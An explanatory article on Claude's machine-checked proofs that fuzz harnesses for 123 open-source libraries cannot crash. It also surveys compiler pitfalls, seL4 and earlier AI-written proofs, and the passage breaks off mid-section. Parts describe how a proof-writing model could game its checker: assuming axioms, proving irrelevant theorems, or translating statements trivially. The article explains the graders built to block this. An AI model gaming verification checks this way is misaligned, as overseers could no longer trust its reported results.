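# How Claude proved security properties of compiled code in 123 open-source libraries

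## What was announced, and the terms needed to follow it

On 22 October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a small San Francisco firm, announced that Anthropic's language model Claude had proved that 239 test programs cannot crash in specified ways. The programs exercise 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other software builds on. The work took a few weeks and produced about 180 million lines of proof in a language called Rocq. Each proof covers one test program and the library code it can reach. It does not cover the rest of the library or other ways a real application might call the same functions.

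Anthropic's announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), gives the number of libraries as 123, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the number of test programs as 239. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) and the Russian-language OpenNET report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) both put the volume of proof at 180 million lines. Three weeks later, the programmer Alperen Keles put it at a billion in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), which links to the same announcement. The smaller figure fits better with OpenNET's report of about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Spread over 239 programs, 180 million lines is roughly 750,000 each, while a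 billion would be more than four million each. Keles may have included other text, such as discarded drafts.

Work of this kind is called formal verification: proving mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement in every case the statement covers. It is decades old and has mostly been too expensive to use. Anthropic gives a security reason for reviving it now. AI models can easily find bugs in software and exploit them, so the usual defences no longer suffice, and defenders need a way to show that a bug is absent. (Claude also found and patched bugs along the way, some of them years old.)

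### Who did the work

Y Combinator's *Jobs at Theorem* describes Theorem as an AI and programming languages research lab, founded in 2025 by Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal. Gross previously did a PhD at MIT on verified cryptographic code that now protects HTTPS connections. In VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship*, Gross estimates that the project took fifteen person-years. Theorem had four employees when it announced a $6 million seed round.

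The Frontier Red Team is the group inside Anthropic that stress-tests AI systems to learn the full extent of what they can do, with a focus on cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. In security jargon, a red team attacks its own side's systems to find the weak points before an adversary does. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page gives the mission as producing evidence of emerging risks and prototyping defences against them, and the proofs are part of the work on defences. Both of Theorem's founders are among the announcement's fifteen authors.

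### From source code to a binary

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C. A processor runs only machine instructions, which are very small steps such as adding two numbers, storing a byte at a given address, or jumping to another instruction if the last result was zero. A compiler translates the source code into these instructions, usually one file at a time. The compiled pieces have gaps where code in one file calls functions in another, because the compiler does not yet know where in memory those functions will be. A second program, the linker, joins the pieces, gives every function and variable an address, and fills the gaps to produce a file called the binary.

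A statically linked binary is a single file into which the linker has copied all the library code the program needs. Claude's proofs are about binaries of this kind, so they concern a fixed sequence of bytes with nothing left to load from elsewhere.

Processors differ in the instructions they accept. Most laptops and servers use the x86 instruction set, and most phones use Arm. The library proofs are about binaries for RISC-V, an open instruction set simpler than either. Someone who uses one of the 123 libraries on an ordinary laptop is therefore running a different binary, built from the same source.

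### Writing past the end of a buffer

The crashes that matter most for security come from memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not touch. A buffer is a stretch of memory set aside to hold data, and the classic error is to write past its end. Here is a C function that copies `n` bytes of input into a buffer with room for eight:

```c
void copy_name(const char *input, int n) {
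    char name[8];
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        name[i] = input[i];
}
```

The eight places in `name` are numbered 0 to 7. If `n` is 9, the last pass through the loop writes to `name[8]`, which is outside the array. The C language does not require a check for this. The compiled code typically adds `i` to the address where `name` starts and stores a byte at the resulting address, overwriting whatever was there.

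The effect of an overflow depends on what is stored next to the buffer. It might be unused padding, in which case the overflow goes unnoticed, or another variable, whose value silently changes. A little further on there is often a return address, which tells the processor where to find its next instruction when the function ends. An attacker who supplies the input also supplies the bytes that overwrite this address, and can sometimes use them to make the program jump to code the attacker has chosen. Compilers and operating systems now make this harder, but overflows are still a standard way to break into a machine. Two related errors are reading past the end of a buffer, which can leak passwords or keys, and using a piece of memory after the program has released it.

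### Fuzzing, and what it leaves untried

The usual way to look for such errors in bulk is fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to see whether any makes it fail. A library can't run on its own, so someone first has to write a fuzz harness, a small program that passes an arbitrary string of bytes to a library function. A harness for an image library might give the bytes to the decoder as if they were an image file, discard the decoded image, and return. The 239 test programs in the announcement are fuzz harnesses, which some accounts call entry points.

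All of them come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects. *OSS-CRS* (2026), a talk from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), puts the number of projects at more than 1,000. It also points out that the harnesses define the threat model. A maintainer who writes a harness decides which functions an attacker is assumed to be able to reach and with what data, and OSS-Fuzz does not test functions that no harness reaches.

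Fuzzing can miss errors like the one in `copy_name`, because if the ninth byte lands in padding, the program keeps running and looks the same as one that passed. Fuzzing services therefore build the code with AddressSanitizer (ASan), a compiler feature that inserts a check before memory accesses. ASan surrounds each buffer with a forbidden zone and stops the program with an error report if a read or write touches that zone. Under ASan, the write to `name[8]` causes a visible crash. ASan does not detect a write that skips past the zone into another live buffer, and it can check only the runs that take place.

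That last restriction is the most serious. Suppose a harness has passed a trillion (10¹²) tests, each on a different 100-byte input. Each byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256¹⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁴⁰, possible 100-byte inputs, and the tests would have covered about one in 7 × 10²²⁸ of them. According to EconoTimes, the proofs cover every input under 64 MB, and the number of those inputs has more than 150 million digits.

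This comparison is somewhat unfair to fuzzers, which do not pick inputs blindly. A modern fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reached, keeps the inputs that reached new code, and makes small changes to them. Most of the 7 × 10²⁴⁰ inputs would fail at the same early check, so a good fuzzer gets far more from a trillion runs than you would expect from the fraction. But if an overflow happens only when one eight-byte field holds a particular value, a trillion random tries at that field have about one chance in 18 million of hitting it. Fuzzers have techniques for the simplest cases, such as copying constants out of the program's own comparisons. They do worse when the value that triggers the bug depends on a sum of several lengths or on a checksum. A long run without a crash is evidence about the inputs the fuzzer tried, and an attacker can look for others.

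### Proof assistants and the proof kernel

A proof avoids the counting problem because it doesn't try inputs one by one. Suppose `copy_name` began with the line `if (n > 8) return;`. Then whenever the write executes, `i` is at least 0 and less than `n`, and `n` is at most 8. So `i` is at most 7, and the write lands inside `name`. This argument holds for every `n` and any content of `input`.

It is also incomplete, because it leaves out an assumption that is easy to miss. The loop also reads from `input`, and that read is safe only if the caller supplied `n` bytes. A binary of 18,000 instructions requires this kind of reasoning throughout, with much more complicated bounds on values, and people who do it on paper drop assumptions.

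A proof assistant is a program in which an author writes definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and which checks every step. The library proofs are written in Rocq, formerly called Coq, which is one of the best-known proof assistants; Lean is another. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by the software research company Galois, calls such tools the most powerful and trustworthy kind of formal method. People have used them to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems. Galois adds that even experts find the proofs time-consuming and error-prone to write. Theorem's *lf-lean*, which describes an earlier case of AI-written verification, surveys landmark projects and puts their median pace at roughly 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year.

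The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Georges Gonthier's proof of it, one of Rocq's early successes, is about 60,000 lines long, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Claude's output was about 3,000 times as long. Length is a poor guide to difficulty here, because a mathematician works hard to keep a proof short and a language model has less reason to.

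Nobody is going to read all 180 million lines, so the reason to trust them is the way Rocq checks proofs. People usually write a Rocq proof as a series of commands called tactics, such as "argue by induction on `n`" or "solve this inequality", instead of spelling out each logical step. Tactics may search by trial and error and run elaborate programs, but they must produce a complete record of the argument in Rocq's core language. The proof kernel, a comparatively small program, then checks each step of that record against a fixed set of logical rules. If a faulty tactic leaves a gap in the record, the kernel rejects the proof.

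So trusting a proof depends very little on the honesty or competence of its author. Before this project existed, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that writing proofs is one of the best applications for language models because it "doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense". The checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again, so a bad attempt wastes only computing time. But when a model reviews code and reports that it looks safe, a confident mistake reads the same as a correct answer.

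The word "nearly" is needed because an untrusted author can still mislead in two ways. The author can assume the hard part as an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. A reviewer can easily catch this because Rocq can list the axioms that a theorem depends on. The author can also prove a theorem that is true but irrelevant, which the kernel cannot detect.

### Specifications and the trusted base

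A program's specification is the precise statement of what is to be proved about it. Specifications are hard to get right. For example, if the specification for a sorting function is "the output is in ascending order", a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it, and a proof assistant will accept the proof. In *The proof is in the spec*, written for the verification company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. They think that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the specifications and models will become the bottleneck.

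Writing a full account of correct behaviour for each of 123 quite different libraries would have been an enormous job, so the project started from their existing fuzz harnesses. A harness implicitly requires the program to finish normally whatever bytes it receives, and OpenNET reports that an automatic process turned the harnesses into formal specifications. This made it feasible to cover so many libraries, but it also means that the proofs show less than full correctness. An image decoder that returned a grey rectangle for every file would pass, provided that it never crashed and that its harness did not inspect the picture.

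A specification about a binary also relies on a machine model, which is a mathematical description of what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory, and of what happens when the program requests a service from the operating system. The proofs need this model because Rocq can reason only about mathematical objects, not a physical chip. If the model describes an instruction incorrectly, a correctly proved statement may be false of the real program.

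A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to hold for the real program. For Claude's proofs, this includes the proof kernel, the specification, the machine model and the processor that eventually runs the code. It doesn't include Claude or the compiler, and excluding the compiler is the main attraction of working on binaries. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026), Malte Leip, who works on similar proofs for x86 at the security firm Zellic, says that targeting the binary dramatically reduces the trusted base compared with formalising source code, partly because the proof no longer relies on the compiler being free of bugs.

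## Why a proof about source code may not cover the program that runs

Most verification projects before this one proved properties of source code. Such a proof shows how the program behaves under the rules of the C language. But the processor runs the compiled binary, which can behave differently if the source breaks a rule of C that the compiler relies on, if the compiler has a bug, or if the binary includes code that was not in the source.

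### A check that the compiler removed

The C standard does not define the result of certain operations, such as reading through a null pointer (an address that refers to nothing) or adding two signed integers whose sum is too large for their type. These are called undefined behaviour, and the 1999 version of the standard has 191 kinds. A compiler may assume that none of them ever happens, which lets it produce faster code. If one does happen, the binary may do anything.

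CERT Coordination Center's *C compilers may silently discard some wraparound checks* (2008) warns of a case that matters for security. Suppose a program receives a length `len` from outside and adds it to `buf`, the address where a buffer starts. On a 32-bit machine, addresses wrap around to zero after 2³² − 1, so a very large length can produce an address below `buf`. Programmers therefore wrote `if (buf+len < buf)` to catch this.

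Under the rules of C, the addition can't wrap. The blog post *GCC vs. CERT* explains that adding an integer to a pointer must give a position in the same object or just past its end, and any other result is undefined. A compiler may therefore cancel `buf` from both sides of the comparison, and the GCC compiler has done so since version 4.2. On GCC's mailing list, Ralph (2008) posted the function on the left below, with the 32-bit x86 instructions that GCC produced for it. The notes on the far right explain each instruction.

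```text
C source                        GCC's instructions
----------------------------    --------------------------------------------------
int foo (char *buf) {           subl $16, %esp               make room on the stack
  volatile int len = 1<<30;     movl $1073741824, 12(%esp)   store len there
  if (buf+len < buf)            movl 12(%esp), %eax          load len
    return 1;                   addl $16, %esp               give the room back
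  else                          shrl $31, %eax               keep only len's top bit
    return 0;                   ret                          return that bit
}
```

The instructions never read `buf`. They return the top bit of `len`, which is 1 only for a negative number, so GCC has turned `buf+len < buf` into `len < 0`. (`volatile` forces the compiler to store `len` and load it again. Without it, GCC could work out the answer in advance and return 0.) Suppose the buffer starts at address 3,500,000,000 and `len` is 2³⁰. Their sum is 4,573,741,824, which wraps around to 278,774,528 in 32 bits. That is less than `buf`, so the programmer expects the function to return 1, but the compiled function returns 0. Someone who treated C addresses as ordinary 32-bit numbers could prove that the check works, but the proof would not hold for the binary.

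The same thing happens with integers. GNU's *Optimizations That Break Wraparound Arithmetic* gives a loop that doubles `j` while `0 < j`. A programmer might expect the loop to stop when `j` overflows, but GCC may drop the test and produce an endless loop. In Google's Native Client, a system for running untrusted code inside a sandbox, a routine cleanup of the source introduced an undefined shift. The compiler then reduced one of the sandbox's safety checks to an instruction that does nothing.

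GCC's developers did not accept that the optimisation was at fault. Three days after CERT's note, Taylor (2008), in *PATCH RFC*, proposed a compiler warning for such cases and an option to turn the optimisation off. Ralph pointed out that the optimisation can also remove a vulnerability. The expression `buf + n < buf + 100` is a clumsy way to check whether `n` fits in a 100-byte buffer. If `n` is 1.5 billion and the buffer is just below the 3 GB mark, `buf + n` wraps around to a small address, and a literal translation would accept the length. GCC 4.3.0 compiled the expression to a test that `n` is at most 99, which rejects that length. Whether the optimisation helps or hurts, reading the source as ordinary arithmetic gives the wrong answer about the binary.

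A careful source proof would catch this problem, because it has to show that undefined behaviour never happens, and for `foo` that would fail at `buf+len`. zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development* says that most of the effort of verifying C or C++ goes into ruling out undefined behaviour. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose C source researchers proved correct in 2009. Their tool inserted a condition before each risky operation, for example that a pointer is not null or that a sum does not overflow, and they had to prove every condition.

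Even so, a proof can easily leave out a rule. C compilers may also assume that pointers to incompatible types never refer to the same memory, and the 2009 proof did not check this. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, added the missing conditions. The old proof needed almost no changes, but they found two places where the kernel broke the rule: the mechanism for reusing memory and a fast routine for filling it. Neither had caused wrong behaviour in the binary they examined.

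### Bugs in compilers

A program can follow every rule of C and still behave incorrectly if the compiler has a bug. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years looking for such bugs with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its global variables. The programs avoid undefined behaviour and don't depend on any of the 52 choices the C standard leaves to compilers, so every correct compiler should produce a binary that prints the same checksum. The team compiled each program with several compilers and compared the output. If one compiler's result differed from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong.

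They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. GCC's developers gave 25 of the reports their highest priority, which holds up a release until someone fixes the bug. Some of the errors needed very little code. One function set a signed variable to 1 and an unsigned variable to 255, then returned whether the first was greater than the second. The version of GCC in Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 compiled it to return "yes" at every optimisation level. (Ubuntu had modified that copy of GCC heavily, and the original did not have the bug.)

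These counts don't measure how often compilers damage ordinary code. Csmith deliberately generates strange programs, and in 2011 those programs could not include strings, floating-point numbers or dynamic memory allocation. Yang and colleagues argue that unusual code matters too, because people who write operating systems or use code generators often produce it and compiler developers rarely test it. When Sewell and colleagues compared most of the seL4 binary with its source, they found no compiler errors, but the seL4 team had run into some earlier and had already rearranged code and turned off compiler options to avoid them. Miscompilation is probably rare in any one program, but a proof about source code can't rule it out.

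### Code outside the source proof

Before a C program reaches its `main` function, startup code from the C library runs and prepares memory. The program then calls the library to allocate memory, compare strings or read files. A source proof usually assumes that these routines work.

Library functions can be much more complicated than the code that calls them. Leip compares two C libraries: glibc, which most Linux systems use, and musl, a simpler alternative that the RISC-V proofs use. For a plain C program, glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before `main` as musl does on RISC-V. The glibc startup code calls `strcmp`, which compares two strings. On the processor that Leip's team chose, glibc uses a hand-optimised assembly version of `strcmp` with 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The musl version, compiled for RISC-V, has 14 instructions and four branches.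 A proof about C source cannot cover the glibc version, because it is written in assembly.

Operating systems have the same problem on a larger scale. The seL4 kernel has about 600 lines of assembly alongside its 9,500 lines of C. In slides for their 2013 paper, Sewell and colleagues list what the original proof assumed to be correct: the compiler, assembly code, boot code, hardware, and the management of hardware and virtual memory.

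### CompCert, a compiler with a proof

One way to close the gap is to prove the compiler correct. CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved in Rocq that if a source program has no undefined behaviour, the compiled program behaves in a way the source allows. The theorem covers every program the compiler accepts, so users don't need a new proof for each one. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* puts the work at about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq.

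Csmith provided an independent test of CompCert. The blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the Csmith paper's finding that, after about six CPU-years of testing, the early-2011 version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors. Yang and colleagues had earlier found bugs in CompCert's unproved parts that made it silently produce wrong code. Sewell and colleagues count five defects, all in the front end, which reads the program's text and turns it into the form that the proof is about. The testing found no errors in the proved parts, which is about the best result one could expect from a verified compiler.

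Someone who relies on CompCert still has to trust that front end, along with its formal definitions of C and of the processor, and any library code that another compiler produced. There is a cost in speed as well. Figures from CompCert's website, which zkSecurity quotes, put its output about 10% behind GCC 4 at optimisation level 1, 15% behind at level 2 and 20% behind at level 3. (Higher levels make the compiler work harder to produce fast code.)

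The seL4 researchers tried CompCert on their kernel but were not satisfied, because the kernel's proof and CompCert's proof relied on different formal definitions of C. The kernel's proof used a definition written for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, while CompCert's used one written for Rocq. If the definitions disagreed about some construct, the two proofs could not be combined to cover the compiled kernel. This was a real danger because operating-system code deliberately breaks the C standard in places.

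### Checking one binary against its source

Sewell and colleagues instead used translation validation, which means checking the result of one compilation without proving anything about the compiler in general. They compiled seL4 for Arm with an ordinary copy of GCC 4.5.1, then proved, one function at a time, that the binary does what the C source does.

To compare the two programs, the team had to put them in the same form. They started from the formal version of the C source used in the 2009 proof, and used a decompiler to turn the binary's machine instructions into mathematical functions. For example, a C function that averages two unsigned integers compiles to three Arm instructions: add the two inputs, shift the sum right by one place, and return. The decompiler turns these into the formula `(r1 + r0) >>> 1`, where `r0` and `r1` are registers, small storage slots in the processor. It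 also proves that the three instructions compute this formula, according to a detailed model of Arm processors from Cambridge.

A separate tool then translates both versions into a simple common language and passes the comparison to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of constraints. The solver mainly looks for an input that makes the two versions return different results. If it proves that none exists, the functions match.

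Loops need more work because the solver can't follow an unlimited number of passes. The tool looks for two points that execution reaches in step, one in the C loop and one in the compiled loop. It also looks for a relation between the variables that holds every time execution reaches those points, then proves that relation by induction. The first plausible candidate worked for 33 of the 43 loops. The other ten took 15 attempts on average, and the most for any loop was 84.

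| Result for seL4 | Optimisation level 1 | Optimisation level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the binary | 11,736 | 12,299 |
| Pairs of functions to compare | 260 | 225 |
| Proved to match | 234 | 145 |
| Proof attempt failed | 0 | 18 |
| Abandoned | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the comparison | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

Most of the 26 functions that the tool abandoned at level 1 control the hardware directly, and the original proof had also left those out. Most of the 18 failures at level 2 occurred because GCC had restructured a loop so much that the tool could not find matching points. None of the 18 is evidence of a compiler bug. Staying at level 1 made system calls (requests from programs to the kernel) 15–20% slower.

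For the functions that match, nobody has to trust the compiler or the linker. A misreading of the C standard doesn't matter either, as long as the binary agrees with the reading used in the source proof. People still have to trust the Arm model, the SMT solvers and the comparison tool, which had some unproved steps. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C*, a 2014 follow-up, describes the reliance on solvers as a weakness and aims to repeat the result with more dependable tools. Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness* reports that researchers have since built a similar toolchain for 64-bit RISC-V.

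Translation validation would not have been enough for the 123 libraries, because it only extends an existing proof about the source code to the binary. Sewell and colleagues could assume that seL4 never triggers undefined behaviour because the earlier team had proved it, and that proof took a great deal of work. Writing seL4 took about two person-years, by the usual estimate. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* puts the verification at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or more than 20 lines for each line of C.

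The tools also accept only a restricted kind of C. They reject programs that take the address of a local variable or use a variable number of arguments, as well as many uses of function pointers. Sewell and colleagues had hoped to try other open-source projects, but these tended to violate the C standard as the parser strictly interpreted it. The team also had to adjust the decompiler each time they changed GCC versions.

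### Proofs about machine code itself

One can also prove the property directly from the instructions, without using the source. In 1989 William Bevier published a proof of KIT, which Sewell and colleagues describe as the first operating system completely verified at the assembly level. KIT had only a few hundred lines of assembly. Before co-writing the 2013 seL4 paper, Magnus Myreen used the decompiler to verify garbage collectors and implementations of the programming language Lisp. Such tools help because a full processor model contains far more detail than a person can comfortably handle, even for a simple instruction.

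Andrew Kennedy and colleagues took the idea further in *Coq: The World's Best Macro Assembler?* (2013). They modeled part of the x86 instruction set in Rocq, then called Coq, so that programmers could write assembly code, prove theorems about it and produce the final bytes inside the proof assistant, without a compiler. zkSecurity's author read the paper about ten years ago and wanted to try the method, but did not because writing the proofs by hand seemed to take too long.

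The author now uses AI agents to write RISC-V assembly and prove it correct in Lean. One example adds two 256-bit numbers in 30 instructions. The theorem states that if memory holds `a` and `b` before the code runs, the place that held `b` holds `a + b` afterwards. The proof takes 20 lines. The author considers RISC-V assembly much easier to reason about than C, because it has only values in registers and memory, with no variable scopes or undefined signed overflow. But the agents wrote this code themselves and knew what each instruction was for. For the 123 libraries, Claude had to work out the purpose of a compiler's optimised output, which the author compares to detective work.

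Direct proofs depend heavily on the machine model, and a model that researchers write for one project may contain mistakes that nobody else would notice. Many projects now share models written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. The standards body RISC-V International has adopted a Sail model of RISC-V. Islaris, a tool published in 2022, uses Sail models of Arm and RISC-V. The models describe every special case of every instruction, so Islaris first uses an SMT solver to discard the cases that can't arise in the program. The user then proves the rest in Rocq. More recently, *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) used the RISC-V model for an AI-assisted proof about a whole operating-system kernel.

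### The case for source proofs

One advantage of source proofs is brevity. The 200,000 lines for seL4 come to about 17 for each instruction of the level 1 binary, while OpenNET's figures give about 33 for Claude's proofs. The seL4 proof also shows much more, since it covers everything the kernel's specification requires and not only the absence of certain crashes. The comparison is imperfect because people wrote one set of proofs and a language model wrote the other, in different proof assistants. Still, there is good reason to expect binary proofs to be longer. In source code, a variable has a name and a type, and the rules of C guarantee that certain pointers never refer to the same memory. The compiler discards most of this information, so anyone writing a binary proof has to recover it from addresses and register values.

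Source proofs are also easier to read. A maintainer can understand a condition such as "`i` is less than `n`" and see which change to the code would break it. The same condition in a binary proof might relate a register to the value stored 12 bytes above the stack pointer.

A source proof can also hold for many processors, and recompiling the program with a newer compiler doesn't invalidate it, as it can a binary proof. However, the formal version of C used for seL4 includes assumptions about byte order and the layout of data in memory, and a proof that uses them may need changes for another kind of processor.

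*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* recommends combining verified source with a verified compiler. An AI model would write new software together with its proof, and the compiler would preserve the proven properties in the binary. This may well be the better choice for new programs, because the proofs would stay readable and the compiler would need to be verified only once. It would help less with existing C libraries, because someone would first have to prove that each one has no undefined behaviour, and users would then have to switch to the verified compiler's slower output.

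Binary proofs avoid both steps. Leip adds that one processor model covers hand-written assembly and programs from many languages and compilers. The main objection to binary proofs used to be the labour they required. Language models have greatly weakened that objection, but the proofs are still hard to read and each one applies to only a single binary.

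## AI-written proofs before the project, 2025 to September 2026

In 2025 it was not yet clear that a language model saved any labour on proofs. That year Galois published an experiment with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can read files, run programs and correct its own work over many steps. The experiment's author asked Claude Code to turn a 2009 research paper, which the author had co-written and mostly forgotten, into definitions and proofs in Lean. The paper describes a way to reason about programs whose threads run at the same time.

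The author told Claude to work through a plan one stage at a time and wrote almost no Lean. Claude first stated each theorem with a placeholder for its proof. It then attempted the proof, ran Lean, read the error messages and tried again. About halfway through the plan, Claude had written 2,535 lines, of which 1,232 were proof.

The author had earlier tried AI models built specifically to prove theorems, but they had not helped, because proving a stated theorem is only part of the job. One theorem, for example, turned out to be false because of a data type chosen much earlier. Claude had to replace the type and rewrite everything that depended on it, which it managed on its second attempt, under close supervision. Occasionally Claude misunderstood a concept in a way that Lean accepted, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments and later relied on them. Finding such mistakes required an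 expert, and they took up so much time that the author thinks the work would have been faster by hand.

In July 2025, staff at Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, spent four person-weeks on a Rocq proof that every transaction the network accepts can pay its fee. They wrote it by hand because the agents of the time were poor at Rocq. A year later, they said they would not be surprised if agents could do more than 95% of it, leaving less than a week of human work. When asked to prove a false statement, the agents still often spent days without making progress, though they found a counterexample immediately when someone asked for one.

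In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that cheap proofs would change the economics of verification, and said he preferred AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code. But someone still has to specify what each proof should show.

### A specification derived from the source

In February 2026 Theorem removed that step for one kind of task. Its project lf-lean translated the 1,276 statements of *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on functional programming and reasoning about programs, from Rocq into Lean. For a translation, "correct" always means the same thing: equivalent to the original. Theorem therefore wrote a tool, rocq-dove, that produces the correctness statement for any piece of Rocq source. People have to review the tool only once, however many translations it checks. It works as follows:

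1. rocq-dove reads the Rocq source and generates the theorem that a valid translation must satisfy.
2. An AI model writes the Lean translation.
3. An existing program converts the Lean back into Rocq, because one proof assistant has to express both sides of the comparison.
4. The model writes a Rocq proof that the original and the converted version are equivalent.
5. A grader checks that the proof is valid, that it proves the generated theorem and that it adds no unsupported assumptions. If a check fails, the model tries again.

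Equivalence here starts from isomorphism. Two types are isomorphic if there are functions `to` and `from` that undo each other. For example, if the source type has the values `true` and `false` and the translated type has `yes` and `no`, `to` can send `true` to `yes` and `false` to `no`. Functions on those types must also agree. If the source defines `not` and the translation defines `not'`, the model must prove that `to (not b) = not' (to b)` for every `b`.

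Isomorphism alone is too weak a check for translated theorems, because any two true propositions count as isomorphic in Lean. A model could translate "my C++ compiler is correct" as "true" and pass, if the compiler really was correct. rocq-dove therefore requires the two statements to match part by part. The grader also stops a model from defining the real numbers as the empty set when the source assumes they exist without defining them. Combined with the axiom that some real numbers exist, that definition would create a contradiction from which the model could prove anything.

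Models completed 1,237 of the 1,276 statements (97%) without help. Of the remaining 39, six were very hard and blocked the other 33. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest. The work had to be divided because some statements depend on as many as 61 others, and models never succeeded when they had to translate a statement together with more than nine dependencies. Theorem instead supplied the dependencies already translated and proved, so that each attempt dealt with one new piece.

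Theorem estimates that people would have needed 2.75 person-years, and claims a 350-fold speed-up. That speed-up is generous, because the 15 hours do not include building rocq-dove or the software that ran the models. The estimate for human work also relies on productivity figures from projects such as seL4, which verified very different material. Textbook statements are also short, and the difficulty rose sharply once a statement had 17 or more lines of new source. So lf-lean was weak evidence that AI could verify a large C library, but better evidence that a specification can come automatically from something that already exists, as the specifications for the 123 libraries later came from their fuzz harnesses.

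### Two bugs outside the proofs

A program called lean-zip was an early test of how useful AI-written proofs are in practice. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean as a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems states that if you compress any data smaller than 1 GB and decompress the result, you get the original data back.

In April 2026 the blogger kirancodes described an attempt to break lean-zip in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that knowing about the proofs would not discourage the Claude agent making the attempt, then gave it the remaining code with fuzzers, AddressSanitizer and similar tools. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 executions. The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they led to the discovery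 of two bugs that the proofs did not cover.

The more serious bug was in the Lean runtime, the C++ support code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To create an array of `n` bytes, the runtime allocates `24 + n` bytes, with 24 for a header. This sum wraps around at 2⁶⁴. If `n` is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the result is 23, so the runtime allocates 23 bytes and then tries to read up to `n` bytes of a file into them. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger the overflow by giving that value as a length in its header. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

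The other bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, a part of lean-zip that the agents had proved nothing about. The code took a length from the file's header and requested that much memory without checking whether the file was that long. A tiny file that claimed to hold several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop.

A security proof should therefore start where untrusted data enters the program and continue down to the instructions the processor runs. The lean-zip proofs left out the archive reader and stopped at the Lean source. A proof about the binary would also cover the addition in the Lean runtime, so the prover would have to show that the sum cannot wrap. But it would catch the second bug only if its specification counted running out of memory as a failure.

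Category Labs had a similar experience. Its fee theorem was about a model of the design. Programmers then wrote the C++ code, which contained a mistake that crashed a node on a test network. The mistake involved a mechanism for running transactions in parallel, which the model left out. The company later proved that the corrected C++ function matches the model.

### A whole operating-system kernel

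By September 2026 the length of a proof was no longer much of an obstacle. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems on the way to the final one. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* goes much further than the company's 2025 experiment and argues that AI can automate the hardest parts of formal verification, but its evidence is mostly from mathematics. Specifying what an operating system should do is a large task in itself, whereas Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line.

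Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT attempted that task with Claude. They first published the work in September and extended it in two revisions, the second dated 11 October. They verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching, using a framework they call MachCSL. The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, which compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions. It runs on several processors at once and has its own file system, and its programmers did not design it for verification.

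The machine model starts from eight copies of the Sail description of a RISC-V processor, running together. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added shared memory, serial ports, an interrupt controller, power failures and a disk controller that writes to memory by itself. The processors and devices can take steps in any order. A step is often smaller than an instruction, because a processor may need several memory reads to look up one address, and another processor can change the lookup table between those reads.

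The main theorem states that the kernel's invariants hold throughout every possible run of this machine that starts with the power off, the compiled kernel's bytes ready to load and a given disk image. It follows, for example, that no user program can corrupt kernel memory and that the file system stays consistent no matter when the power fails. The first revision added a theorem about what a user sees. If someone types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed errors.

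These theorems only limit what the system may do, so a kernel that froze at startup would satisfy them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore point out that one can run xv6 in an emulator and see that it prints. They also did not prove that one program cannot learn another's secrets.

The trusted base consists of the proof kernel, the Sail model and its translation into Rocq, the added models, the command that lists the axioms, and a Python script that copies the binary into Rocq. It doesn't include the compiler or linker, because the theorem is about the binary.

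### Reasoning about one processor at a time

With eight processors, there are far too many possible orderings to consider one by one. Suppose two processors each add 1 to a shared counter that holds 5. The addition may compile to three instructions: load, add, store. If both processors load 5 before either stores, both store 6 and one addition is lost. Programmers prevent this with a lock, which only one processor can hold at a time.

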